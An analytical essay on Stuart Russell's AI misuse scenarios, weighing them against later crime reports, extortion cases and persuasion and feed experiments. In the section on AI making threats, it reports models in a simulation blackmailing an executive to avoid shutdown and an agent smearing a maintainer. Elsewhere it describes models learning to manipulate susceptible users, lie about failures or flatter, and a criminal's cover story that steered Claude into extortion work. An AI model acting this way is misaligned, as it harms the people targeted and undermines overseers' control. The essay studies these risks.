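# Stuart Russell's Misuse Scenarios in Human Compatible: Blackmail, Deepfakes, Surveillance and Behavior Control

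## What Russell's chapter describes and what it assumes

*Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* (2019) is a book for general readers by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook. The book is mainly about how people can keep control of machines more capable than themselves, but Chapter 4, "Misuses of AI", is about people who use AI to do harm on purpose. Pages 103 to 110 cover four ways a government or company can do this: watching everyone, blackmailing people one at a time, filling their information environment with falsehood, and training them by reward and punishment.

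Russell offers the chapter as a warning and asks readers to treat it as a call to act. He writes that it is "likely to be outdated even before it attains printed form." The scenarios are short, some only a paragraph long, and he gives no dates or probabilities for them.

### The automated Stasi

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, kept files on most of the country's households, monitored phone calls, read letters and hid cameras in apartments and hotels. It preferred to break dissidents psychologically rather than jail or kill them. This took an enormous amount of labor. Russell cites estimates (page 104) that more than a quarter of working-age adults were informants and that the paper files ran to twenty billion pages, more than any human organization could process and act on. These numbers are better treated as illustrations than as measurements, because his endnotes for them point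 to Wikipedia's article on the Stasi and a book about the Inquisition.

AI removes the limit that human labor places on surveillance. Intelligence agencies have long used software that recognizes voices and picks out key words. A system that understands what people say and do, in speech, text or video, can also replace human listeners and analysts, and it can do so for the whole population at once. Russell compares this to giving every citizen a personal Stasi operative, on duty around the clock. He adds that much of the necessary data already exists in relatively free countries, where companies collect records of purchases, browsing, calls, jobs and health, and phones and cars reveal their owners' locations.

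### Blackmail with money as the reward

Russell moves from monitoring people's behavior to changing it. The first method he describes, which he calls "rather crude", is automated blackmail. A system that already monitors what someone writes or says spots misconduct, writes to the person, and extorts as much money as it can, with no human handling the individual case. A government or spy agency could use the same method to extract obedience instead.

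What makes this more than a mass mailing is reinforcement learning: training in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that earn more. The number is the reward signal. A harmless case shows the whole loop. Suppose a program sends fundraising emails for a charity and can write in two styles, formal or chatty. Its reward is 1 if the reader donates and 0 otherwise. It starts by sending 100 emails in each style. The formal ones bring 2 donations and the chatty ones 5, so its estimates of what an email earns are 0.02 and 0.05. From then on it writes chattily nine times out of ten, and formally the tenth time in case the early results were a fluke. Over the next 1,000 emails it can expect 900 × 0.05 + 100 × 0.02 = 47 donations, where an even split would bring 35. After each email it also corrects the estimate for the style it used:

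new estimate = old estimate + (reward − old estimate) ÷ (emails sent so far in that style)

If the 101st chatty email brings a donation, the estimate rises from 0.05 to about 0.059. The program makes this update without any information about why chattiness works. If the charity changes the reward from "a donation" to "dollars received", the same rule may lead the program to favor formal emails instead. Two formal donors giving $100 each are worth $2 per email sent, while five chatty donors giving $10 each are worth 50 cents.

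Russell calls money "the perfect reward signal" for such an algorithm. On page 56 he explains why that is unusual. Games suit reinforcement learning because the score comes with the rules, but in the real world designers have often defined the reward badly and got bizarre behavior. A blackmailer avoids this problem because the payment is a number, arrives without anyone having to judge the system's work, and is exactly what the blackmailer wants. Russell therefore expects these systems to improve rapidly.

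Russell's evidence that this had already begun is a conversation from early 2015. He suggested to a computer security expert that blackmail systems driven by reinforcement learning might soon become feasible, and the expert "laughed and said it was already happening". Russell does not name the expert or cite a source for the remark, and it is unclear what "it" referred to. The expert may have meant only that software was sending threats, which is a much weaker claim than that software was learning from the payments which threats work. Russell adds one case, Delilah, which he calls the first widely publicized blackmail bot, identified in July 2016.

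### Messages, feeds and fakes

A subtler way to change behavior is to change what people believe. Advertisers and propagandists have done this for centuries, but Russell argues that AI systems can do it in new ways (page 105). A system that tracks what someone reads and probably knows can tailor a message to that person, keeping it close enough to what they will accept. It can also detect whether the person opened the message, how long they spent on it and which links they followed, and adjust accordingly. This works like the charity program, but with reading time in place of donations and a separate set of estimates for every reader.

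Russell says that feed algorithms, the software that chooses which posts a social media user sees, have already had an "insidious effect on political opinions" in this way. His argument is in chapter 1, on pages 8 and 9. Companies typically design these algorithms to maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what appears. Russell says that making users more predictable achieves this better than just learning what they like, because it is easier to supply predictable users with items they will click on. People with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, he writes, so the algorithm pushes users toward more extreme views.

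A hypothetical example shows how changing a user could increase clicks. The user initially clicks on 30 of every 100 moderate posts. Extreme posts get only 2 clicks from the first 20, but they gradually change the user, who then clicks on 48 of the next 80, for a total of 50 clicks from 100 posts. An algorithm that optimizes only for the next click would stop showing extreme posts early, while one that optimizes for total clicks over months could find the higher total.

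The effect depends largely on which kind of algorithm a company runs, as Russell concedes in an endnote. A simple system that learns from past examples may not produce it, unless the company also tests variants on users and keeps the most successful ones. He writes that systems that learn by trial and error will produce it if they keep track of the user's state or history. In the main text, he omits these conditions and writes that the consequences "include the resurgence of fascism" and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO. He also gives no citation for the link between extremity and predictability, which is a plausible guess. Experiments are needed to find out whether feeds change real users this way.

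Russell next discusses deepfakes, realistic AI-made video or audio of people saying or doing things they never said or did. He expected that making one would soon take little more than a verbal description, so almost anyone could do it. His example is a cell phone video of a senator taking a bribe from a cocaine dealer. He writes that such content "can induce unshakeable beliefs in things that never happened". The endnote gives weak support for this general claim. It cites a 2012 Derren Brown show in which one unsuspecting person comes to believe that meteors are destroying the world.

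False accounts do harm through volume. Bots can post billions of comments and recommendations a day, and truthful messages between people get lost among them. Online marketplaces that depend on ratings, such as eBay and Amazon, were already fighting such accounts constantly when Russell wrote.

### Rewards and punishments from the state

A government could also skip persuasion and reward good behavior directly. Russell observes (page 106) that such a system "treats people as reinforcement learning algorithms". The state hands out the reward, and the citizen is in the position of the email program. He explains that officials might find this attractive because they reason that everyone would be better off if everyone behaved well and contributed to the country, that technology can now measure behavior and attitudes, and that a system of monitoring, rewards and punishments will therefore make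 everyone better off. He names no country here, but the obvious comparison is China's social credit system, a collection of blacklists, rewards and ratings for firms and people.

Russell has three objections. The first is the psychic cost of living under intrusive monitoring and coercion. Kindness becomes a way to collect points, and everybody knows it, so visiting a sick friend in hospital means no more than stopping at a red light. The second is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking what it measured once people are rewarded for scoring well on it. Russell's example is a college ranking that used faculty salaries as a sign of faculty quality. Salaries rose, and their connection with quality tended to disappear. The third is that a single scale of virtue ignores how many different kinds of people a successful society may need.

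The objections about psychological harm and Goodhart's law assume different responses to scoring. Scoring damages friendship only if people take the score seriously enough to live by it. If they mostly learn to game it, the scheme fails to achieve its own aims but may leave their private lives largely unaffected. Evidence for one objection therefore doesn't automatically support the other.

### A right to mental security

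In response to the attack on information, Russell proposes a right to mental security, "the right to live in a largely true information environment" (page 107). He models it on Article 3 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which protects the security of the person. Article 19 is an obstacle because it protects the right to impart information through any media and makes no exception for false information. Democracies have good reasons to fear government control of speech, but Russell thinks they have naïvely trusted that truth wins in the end.

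Russell thinks existing defenses are weak because reputation is circular. People trust a source because other trusted sources vouch for it. If enough falsehood circulates, this vouching stops working, and reliable outlets lose trust while unreliable ones gain it. The technologist Aviv Ovadya calls this collapse of trusted information an "infopocalypse".

One remedy is to supply some facts that are as close to certain as possible. Notaries do this for property and legal documents. They are disinterested third parties who can lose their licenses, and Russell would like fact-checkers to have formal standards, qualifications and licensing too. Another remedy is to make lying expensive. He reports that hotel sites have far less biased ratings if they accept reviews only from guests who booked and paid through the site, since a fake review there costs the price of a room. He is generally wary of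 legal penalties, because nobody wants a Ministry of Truth, but he makes an exception for fictitious audio and video recordings of real people. Many places already forbid recording a phone call without permission, and a ban on fabricating one seems to him a reasonable extension.

The hotel case is a good one, but it works because the site can check who stayed there, and most political claims have no similar record to check. The remedies also cover only falsehood. A blackmailer with a true secret does not violate anyone's right to true information, and Russell proposes no limit in these pages on collecting the data.

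### What Russell has said since

Russell gave the BBC's Reith Lectures in 2021. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell Chosen As 2021 BBC Reith Lecturer* (2021) announced that their themes would be jobs, military conflict and human behavior. His clearest later statements on the misuse scenarios are in two submissions to the US Senate.

In July 2023 he was more careful about feeds. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, bases the claim on "theoretical analysis and simulations" and blames company secrecy for the lack of large-scale experiments. He now bases the claim that extreme users are more predictable on "common sense". But according to the transcript, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-108*, he told the senators the same day, without qualification, that feed algorithms had learned to maximize clicks "by manipulating human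 users and polarizing societies". His view seems not to have changed, though he was franker about the evidence when he had room to discuss it.

Russell became more specific about disinformation, saying that a system could take everything a person has published online, write a campaign for that person alone, and "do that for a million people before lunch". He again asked for licensing and standards for fact-checkers, comparing fact-checkers to courts, which have rules for finding out what is true but don't decide it in advance. In the written testimony, he also turned the 2019 suggestion about fake recordings into a proposed rule against depicting real people in fictitious events, with an exception for good-faith satire.

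That testimony's list of risks from existing systems does not include blackmail. Neither does the statement Russell gave a Senate forum that December, *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023), which focuses mostly on loss of control. He does cite an estimate, from Lyric Jain's testimony to a House of Lords committee, that Russia's 2016 disinformation campaign against the United States cost roughly $20 million and would by then have cost closer to $1,000.

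His statements from November 2026 continue the shift. In an interview reported in Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026), he again worried about misuse, this time about biological weapons made with AI models that anyone can download and strip of safeguards. He also warned that chatbots trained to please may tell users what they want to hear. Later that month, Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026) reported him asking who stays in charge as AI agents gain autonomy.

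### What has to be true

The four scenarios lean on a handful of assumptions, most of which Russell leaves unstated.

- Someone can join the data up. Phone records, purchases and camera footage sit with different owners under different laws, and Russell says only that intelligent systems can piece them together.
- Feedback is plentiful. A feed gets it by the second. A blackmailer may wait days for an answer, and silence could mean that the victim is poor, unafraid, or never saw the message.
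- Each extra target costs almost nothing. Jain's estimate, a 20,000-fold fall in cost, is about producing and spreading messages. Persuading people, or collecting a ransom without getting caught, may not have become cheaper at the same rate.
- People believe their eyes and ears. This sits awkwardly with information collapse, in which people no longer know what to believe. Both could happen, to different people or at different times, but a study that finds widespread distrust is not evidence of widespread gullibility.
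- Defenses lag behind. Russell expected protection to come mainly from companies and volunteers.
- The wrongdoer is a human who uses AI as a tool. His own account of feeds does not fit this, since companies there wanted clicks and nobody had to want extremism. By 2023 he also thought that language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text, might pick up goals of persuasion from the human writing they imitate.

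Russell gives no dates or odds to check for these scenarios, so each one needs more basic questions. These are whether the technique works, whether anyone has used it, on how many people and with what results, and whether a learning machine did the work. The last question matters because blackmail, propaganda and informers are all older than computers. A new case supports Russell only if the machine did something that people could not have done themselves, or could not have afforded.

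## Blackmail and faked intimate images in crime records and case reports

Delilah, the only blackmail program Russell names, falls well short of the system he describes. His source, Litan (2016), *Have you met Delilah?*, is a blog post by an analyst at the research firm Gartner that passed on a security company's findings. The program reached people's computers through adult and gaming sites, collected details about their families and workplaces, and could film them through their webcams. The criminals behind it used this material to push victims into helping them from inside the companies where they worked, which fits Russell's remark that a blackmailer could extract obedience instead of money. But Delilah still needed "a high level of human involvement" to pick out the people worth extorting, which is work that automated blackmail is supposed to eliminate. It was also buggy enough to freeze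 victims' screens for more than ten seconds at a time.

Criminals have since automated some of the picking without AI. Between May and August 2025, they sent out Stealerium, a free spyware program, in several email campaigns, some with tens of thousands of messages. According to *Not Safe for Work*, by the security company Proofpoint, the program compares the titles of open browser pages with a list of words connected with pornography. If it finds a match, it captures the screen and takes a picture through the webcam. Proofpoint thinks criminals probably use the pictures for sextortion, which is blackmail by threatening to publish sexual images, but it describes no victims. A keyword list also finds only the kinds of embarrassing material its author thought of, and a program would have to read someone's correspondence to find an affair in it.

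### The price of finding a secret

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, tested whether a language model could do that reading. They used half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet each employee's emails and asked it to describe everyone that person was writing to. They didn't mention affairs. The model identified one man's wife, from messages about groceries and errands, and a colleague he flirted with and met in secret. It correctly concluded that he was having an affair.

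Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model that could do this reliably, and running it on the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars. It is unclear how many usable secrets the model missed. The emails have been public for over twenty years, so they may have been in its training data.

False alarms matter less to a criminal than to most users of AI. In another of the paper's tests, a model searched a million images from the web and flagged 210 as financially sensitive, but the researchers found that only 12 of them were. A bank couldn't work with that error rate, but a blackmailer who threatens the wrong person loses little more than the time spent on an email.

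Carlini and colleagues use a simple formula for whether an attack pays. In plain words, it is:

value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of the attack

Putting the Enron test into this formula takes four assumptions.

- Reading all 150 mailboxes costs $3,000. "Several thousand dollars" could well mean more.
- One person in the 150 has a secret worth money, as in the test.
- That person brings in $690. This is the average loss per sextortion complaint in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), among people who gave their age. The average includes those who lost nothing and leaves out everyone who never complained. It also concerns sexual images, and people might pay more or less to hide an affair.
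- Breaking into the mailboxes, sending the threat and collecting the money cost nothing.

On these assumptions, the attack loses $2,310 ($690 × 1 − $3,000). If the model's price falls tenfold and nothing else changes, the attack makes $390 ($690 × 1 − $300).

The last assumption is plainly false, so the profit could easily disappear. A profit of $390 from 150 mailboxes falls to zero if breaking into each one costs $2.60. Once reading the mail costs little, the scheme's profit depends on the cost of breaking in and the chance that victims will pay.

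The tenfold fall in price, at least, is realistic. When the paper came out, GPT-4o-mini was already better than the original GPT-4 at finding passwords in the Enron emails, at less than a hundredth of the price. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $3 per million tokens (word fragments) of input. By the end of September 2025, China's DeepSeek was charging $0.28 for the same amount with V3.2-Exp, which scored higher on common reasoning and coding tests. The cheaper model might not have spotted the affair, but by then criminals were already using language models for harder work than reading mail.

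### Extortion with language models in 2025 and 2026

In the best-documented case, a criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to steal data from at least 17 organizations in about a month and threatened to publish it. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), Claude, the AI model behind the tool, helped choose which data to take, worked out from the victims' finances how much to demand, and wrote the threats. The demands ranged from about $75,000 to over $500,000. The criminal set the goal, wrote the standing instructions, made up a cover story about authorized security testing, and ran the operation.

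Claude did far more here than Delilah could, especially in tailoring the threat to the victim. But the victims were organizations, and a gang could have handled 17 of them by hand, though more slowly. The closest match to Russell's scenario is an option in the "profit plans" that Claude drew up for the criminal, which was to blackmail an organization's major donors individually, with a price range for each. Anthropic does not report that the criminal tried this, or that any of the 17 organizations paid.

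The same report describes a member of a Russian-language hacking forum who used Claude to turn stolen browsing data into profiles of the victims. A criminal who combined these profiles with tailored threats would be carrying out most of Russell's scheme, but Anthropic does not report anyone doing both.

In 2026 some extortion groups used language models mainly to gain leverage in negotiations. *Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations* (Uren, 2026) describes how the group FulcrumSec stole data from the drugmaker Novo Nordisk and demanded $25 million. The group said a team of AI agents had analyzed the company's private drug-discovery models and that the stolen data could save a competitor three to five years. FulcrumSec had every reason to exaggerate, but there is some outside support for its claims. The security firm GuidePoint studied the group's analysis of one victim's databases and,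 in a passage quoted by TechCentral.ie, judged the work "implausible" without AI, inside knowledge or prolonged human attention. This is better evidence for Russell than the 17 organizations, because the analysis might not have been worth a person's time.

Overall, GuidePoint Security's analysts see AI as a productivity tool for criminals. Their report, *GRIT Q2 2026 Ransomware and Cyber Threat Insights* (2026), calls the feared new class of AI-driven attacks "largely unrealized".

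Criminals have found it harder to automate collecting payment than breaking into systems. In late June 2026, in an attack that the security company Sysdig named JadePuffer, an AI agent broke into a server, moved on to a second system, encrypted a database and left a ransom note. The agent did most of the work, though CyberScoop points out that it did not carry out every step. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent just ran a full ransomware attack* (2026), the agent never saved the decryption key, so a victim who paid could not have recovered the data. Uren reports that the payment address in the note was the sample address from Bitcoin's documentation, so victims had no working way to send the money that Russell expected to be the ideal reward signal.

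Two human hackers who used AI also struggled to turn their access into cash, though one broke into nine Mexican government agencies and the other into at least 14 companies. AI can write the threat. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) presents a laboratory prototype that runs a whole attack without a human operator, including a personalized extortion note. But victims pay only if they believe the threat and expect the blackmailer to keep a promise, and Uren notes that a falling share of victims pay to keep stolen data private.

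The thefts have become larger and more automated. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for extorting companies by threatening to leak their data. In one theft, they took data belonging to roughly 200 customers of a single software provider, and AI agents did nearly all the work. In most of the hacking operations Anthropic describes, humans still set the targets and reviewed what the agents had taken.

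One case in the same report involves fraud, not blackmail, but it matters more for Russell's scenario because the system corresponded individually with thousands of people for money, as automated blackmail would need to do. A Chinese app studio ran more than 4,700 AI personas on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, these personas talked to at least 25,000 people, who had to pay for more messages once they used up their quota. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages. The studio still hired real people for video calls, which the personas couldn't manage.

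None of these criminals or researchers trained a system by reinforcement learning on what blackmail victims paid, and there seems to be no public report of anyone doing so. So neither the central part of Russell's scenario nor the security expert's remark that it was "already happening" in 2015 has a documented example. This is only weak evidence that no such system exists, because a victim couldn't tell one from an ordinary system. Such systems would probably be rare in attacks on companies, which produce too few results for a program to learn by trial and error which threats work. FulcrumSec, for example, claims 25 victims since about September 2025. Someone who blackmailed private individuals could collect thousands of results.

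### Complaints to the FBI

Blackmail of individuals is common. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 89,129 complaints of extortion in 2025, with losses of $122 million, and more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion. The two counts may overlap, so they can't be added together. On average, complainants under 20 lost about $115 to sextortion, and those over 60 lost about $2,430.

Of all complaints to the FBI, 22,364 mentioned AI. Of these, 1,764 were about extortion, with losses of $2.9 million. They make up 2% of all extortion complaints, but this figure does not measure how much extortion involves AI or how much is automated. The FBI counts a complaint as related to AI if it contains a reference to AI, so the number depends on what victims noticed and chose to mention. Someone who receives a threatening message usually cannot tell whether a person or a program wrote it. A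 victim who mentions AI may be guessing, or may be referring to a fabricated picture used by a human blackmailer.

The FBI's breakdown by type of crime covers only about 13,500 of the 22,364 complaints, with no explanation for the rest. There is also no earlier count for comparison, since this was the center's first annual report with a section on AI, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark*.

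The figures are therefore compatible with either almost no automated blackmail or a great deal of it. Automation would probably make the most difference by saving criminals time. If a young victim brings in $115 on average, an hour or two of a criminal's labor is a large part of the cost, and a program that handled the conversation would make many more victims worth pursuing.

### Blackmail without a secret

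The blackmailer in Russell's scenario has to find real misconduct first, but image generators let a criminal fabricate a nude from an ordinary photograph on someone's social media page. The FBI warned in June 2023 that more victims were reporting sextortion with fakes made from their own posts. CBS News reported that a 16-year-old boy in Kentucky died by suicide in February 2025 after a blackmailer demanded $3,000 and threatened to send an AI-made nude of him to his family and friends.

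Fabrication changes both sides of Carlini's formula. Nearly anyone with a photograph online becomes a possible victim, compared with one in 150 Enron employees, and the blackmailer no longer has to break into a mailbox or pay for a model to read it. The profit per victim might fall, since some people will refuse to pay over a picture they know is fake. But victims fear that other people will believe it, and a teenager may not want to take that chance.

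Child-protection groups have recorded steep increases in AI-made abuse images, though their numbers mostly don't measure blackmail. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of child sexual exploitation in the United States, received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the vast majority of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found abuse material in data it gathered for training AI, so most of that year's increase did not come from newly faked images. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse material and gets it removed, confirmed 3,440 AI-made videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. The video count is better evidence that offenders are making more of this material, but an offender may make a video to keep or trade without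 ever contacting the child.

The FBI's figures are much smaller. People aged 17 or younger filed 13,168 complaints with its center in 2025, and 355 of them mentioned AI. Children who are ashamed or frightened often tell no one, so these figures are surely too low, but nobody has a good estimate of the true number.

Lawmakers have adopted part of Russell's proposal to penalize fabricated recordings of real people. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including fakes that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones. It also punishes threats to publish them, with up to 18 months in prison for a fake of an adult and 30 months for a fake of a minor. Since May 19, 2026, online platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission can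 act against those that don't. Removal is a limited defense against blackmail because it happens only after the blackmailer has published the image.

The act covers only intimate images, so it excludes Russell's example of a fake video of a senator taking a bribe. In 2025, Denmark's government proposed a broader rule that would use copyright law to give people a right to stop others from sharing realistic digital imitations of their appearance or voice, with an exception for parody and satire. This would cover the senator, but it relies on demands for removal and compensation, which a blackmailer hiding in another country can ignore. Neither measure would help the Enron employee, whose secret was true, but ordinary extortion law would if the police could find the blackmailer.

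### When an AI system makes the threat itself

A separate worry from Russell's is that an AI system might threaten someone to further its own goal, without any human asking it to. In simulations that Anthropic published in June 2025, models managing a fictional company's email learned that an executive was about to shut them down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so about as often. Anthropic had designed the situation to leave the models few other options, and said it had seen no such behavior in real use. The nearest real incident came in February 2026, when Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the plotting software Matplotlib, rejected code from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. By his account, the agent then researched him and published a blog post attacking his character and motives. The agent had no secret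 to reveal and asked for no money, so the post was closer to a public smear than to blackmail. The agent's anonymous operator later wrote that they had supervised it very little and had not reviewed the post before it went up.

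## Experiments and surveys on tailored messages, social media feeds and deepfakes

Researchers have trained several systems on the engagement, approval and changes of opinion of real or simulated people. Nobody has documented a blackmail program that learns from its victims' payments.

### Learning to change people

Russell helped to build one of the simulations himself. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, a paper he co-wrote, created artificial users and a recommender, or feed algorithm. Each user has a preference, and the better an item matches it, the more engagement the item produces. Users don't always pick the best match, though. When all items are equally common, the rule is:

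chance of picking an item ∝ e^(β × match)

Users with a high β are predictable. Suppose a feed shows two posts, one with a match of 1 and one with a match of 0. A user with a β of 1 picks the better match 73% of the time, and a user with a β of 4 picks it 98% of the time. A recommender that raises users' β from 1 to 4 therefore gains about a third more engagement without finding better posts. This arithmetic underlies Russell's claim that feeds profit from predictable users.

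In the simulation, β depended on what a user liked, and users drifted towards preferences that they expected the feed to satisfy. A recommender trained for long-term engagement moved users away from their original preferences and towards similar ones. It scored 7.49 for engagement, against 5.71 for a recommender that optimised only one step ahead. When the researchers scored the same choices by users' original preferences, the long-term recommender's score fell to −0.08, so on average its users ended up choosing things they would originally have found worthless. The one-step recommender also shifted users' preferences, but less.

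The result depends on the researchers' decisions to have some preferences make users more predictable and to choose a setup in which a long-term recommender would exploit this. The simulation therefore shows that the argument is coherent. If such preferences exist and a feed can move people towards them, training can produce a recommender that does so. The simulation can't show that extreme political views are such preferences, or that real people are so easy to move.

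Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, asked whether a language model would learn to single out susceptible people. They trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to win approval from users simulated by another language model. In one setting, users talked to it as they would to a therapist, about habits such as drug use. Most approved of sound advice, but a minority approved when the model encouraged the habit. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognize them from background details and encouraged their habits, while giving everyone else sound advice.

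Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found nothing unusual about the model trained with users of whom 2% were susceptible. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data helped in some settings and backfired in others. In one setting, the model had learned to lie about failed ticket bookings, but with the filter it stopped lying and talked users out of booking instead.

No real people took part in this study, and the therapy model mostly learned whom to indulge, which is different from changing what someone wants. A partial real-world parallel is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because it flattered users. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited flattery. It did not report that the model treated susceptible users differently.

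The best test on real people used changes of opinion as feedback. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's view. A chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the largest predicted shift. On a 100-point scale of agreement, this added 2.3 points to the average shift for freely downloadable models, but only 0.6 points for the leading companies' models. A model small enough to run on a laptop went from about 6 points to 9.

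So learning from feedback makes a system better at changing minds, though the gains so far are modest. The researchers could also ask people what they believed before and after, while a propagandist usually has to rely on clicks and reading time, which are much poorer evidence of a changed mind.

### Experiments on real feeds

In July 2023, the same week that Russell blamed company secrecy for the lack of large-scale experiments on social media feeds, *Science* published reports of such experiments. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to study more than 20,000 users on each platform. For three months around the 2020 US election, some of these users saw the newest posts first instead of the usual ranked feed. This group spent less time on the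 platforms and saw a different mix of political content, but their attitudes and polarization did not detectably change.

This seems to count against Russell, but a later experiment gives a reason to doubt that the question is settled. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Switching the algorithm off had no effect on political attitudes, as in the Meta study, but switching it on for people who had been using the chronological feed moved their views on policy and current events to the right by 0.12 standard deviations. The shift was small but visible in individual answers. For example, 25% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who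 stayed on the chronological feed.

The asymmetry probably has something to do with whom people follow. The algorithm showed users more posts by political activists than the chronological feed did, and less than half as many by news organizations. People who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists, and they keep seeing posts from accounts they follow after they switch it off. If this is right, the Meta experiment may have removed the algorithm after it had already changed whom people followed. But only 24% of users had been on the chronological feed at the start, mostly by choice, and they may simply react differently from other people.

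Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 US campaign. It moved posts that expressed hostility to the other party, or contempt for democratic norms, up for some participants and down for others. People who saw more of these posts felt about two points colder towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw fewer felt about two points warmer. Scimex's *Tweaking the feed on X can change our political polarisation* compares the shift to at least three years of ordinary change.

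These results support part of Russell's claim. A feed can change political opinions, and the order of posts can make people more hostile. But X's own algorithm had no detectable effect on hostility between the parties or on party allegiance, whether people switched it on or off. It also moved opinion in one direction, and the shift seems to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly moved. If the algorithm were pushing everyone towards whichever extreme made them easier to predict, Democrats should have moved left.

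None of these experiments measured whether users became more predictable, so that part of the claim remains a guess. A platform could use data it already has to test whether its forecasts of a person's clicks improve faster on the algorithmic feed than on a chronological one.

### Personal data and the amount of argument

Russell expected messages to work better when a system fits them to the reader. The best-known evidence for this, which has recently become weaker, is *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In this study, 900 people debated either a person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. GPT-4 with these facts was more persuasive than human opponents, increasing by 81% the odds that participants moved towards its side. GPT-4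 without them was not detectably more persuasive than humans.

Comparing GPT-4 with the personal facts to GPT-4 without them isolates the effect of personal data. The paper originally reported this difference as significant, but in September 2026 Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported a calculation error in *Author Correction* (2026). The corrected estimate is still large, at 49% higher odds, but the uncertainty ranges from a 3% reduction to a 128% increase, so the experiment was too small to tell whether the personal facts helped.

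Larger trials suggest that tailoring messages helps a little. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 trial involved 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Some models received a participant's initial opinion and the reasons the participant gave for it, and others were also trained on demographic and political details. Personalization added 0.43 points on average and never more than 1. Telling a model to give facts and evidence added 2.3 points over a basic instruction to be persuasive. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points of persuasion, so on that estimate the average effect of personalization was about the same as that of one and a half more claims.

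Findings on personalization are mixed in other studies. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that customized messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites three experiments on voters by Lin and colleagues, in which an analysis ranked personalization as the most effective strategy. That analysis was done after the fact, so it is weaker evidence than a randomized comparison.

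Some of the disagreement may come from the format. Salvi's team limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences per stage of the debate, which left little room for facts and might have made the choice of argument matter more. The trials also tested a limited version of Russell's idea, since a short questionnaire provides much less information about a person than years of messages and browsing. A chatbot with no prior data about a person still adapts to what that person says. In the 2025 trial, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message, though they also had room for more claims.

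The amount of argument chatbots produce explains much of their persuasive advantage. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared chatbots with crowd workers, fundraisers and elite debaters, four of them world champions. The chatbots were more persuasive than every group, beating the debaters by 4.6 points. A typical chatbot reply had 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited a chatbot to human length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its advantage over debaters who had trained against it disappeared.

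Most of the effect fades, so a campaign that wanted lasting change would have to keep talking to people. In the 2025 trial, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, the chatbots' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Persuasion might not need to have a lasting effect if the goal is only to get someone to act today. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that chatbot conversations averaging seven minutes raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathized with the cause. The chatbot versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures,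 and instructing the chatbot to give information produced the fewest. Trials that measure opinions are therefore limited evidence about tailoring. Personal data adds little to a chatbot's effect on opinions, but it might add more to its effect on what people do.

All these trials paid people for their attention. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* that, in Lin's experiments, about six minutes with a chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris, roughly four times the effect of a typical political advertisement. But as Nature Asia (2025) points out, the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and a campaign can't make a voter talk to a chatbot for six minutes.

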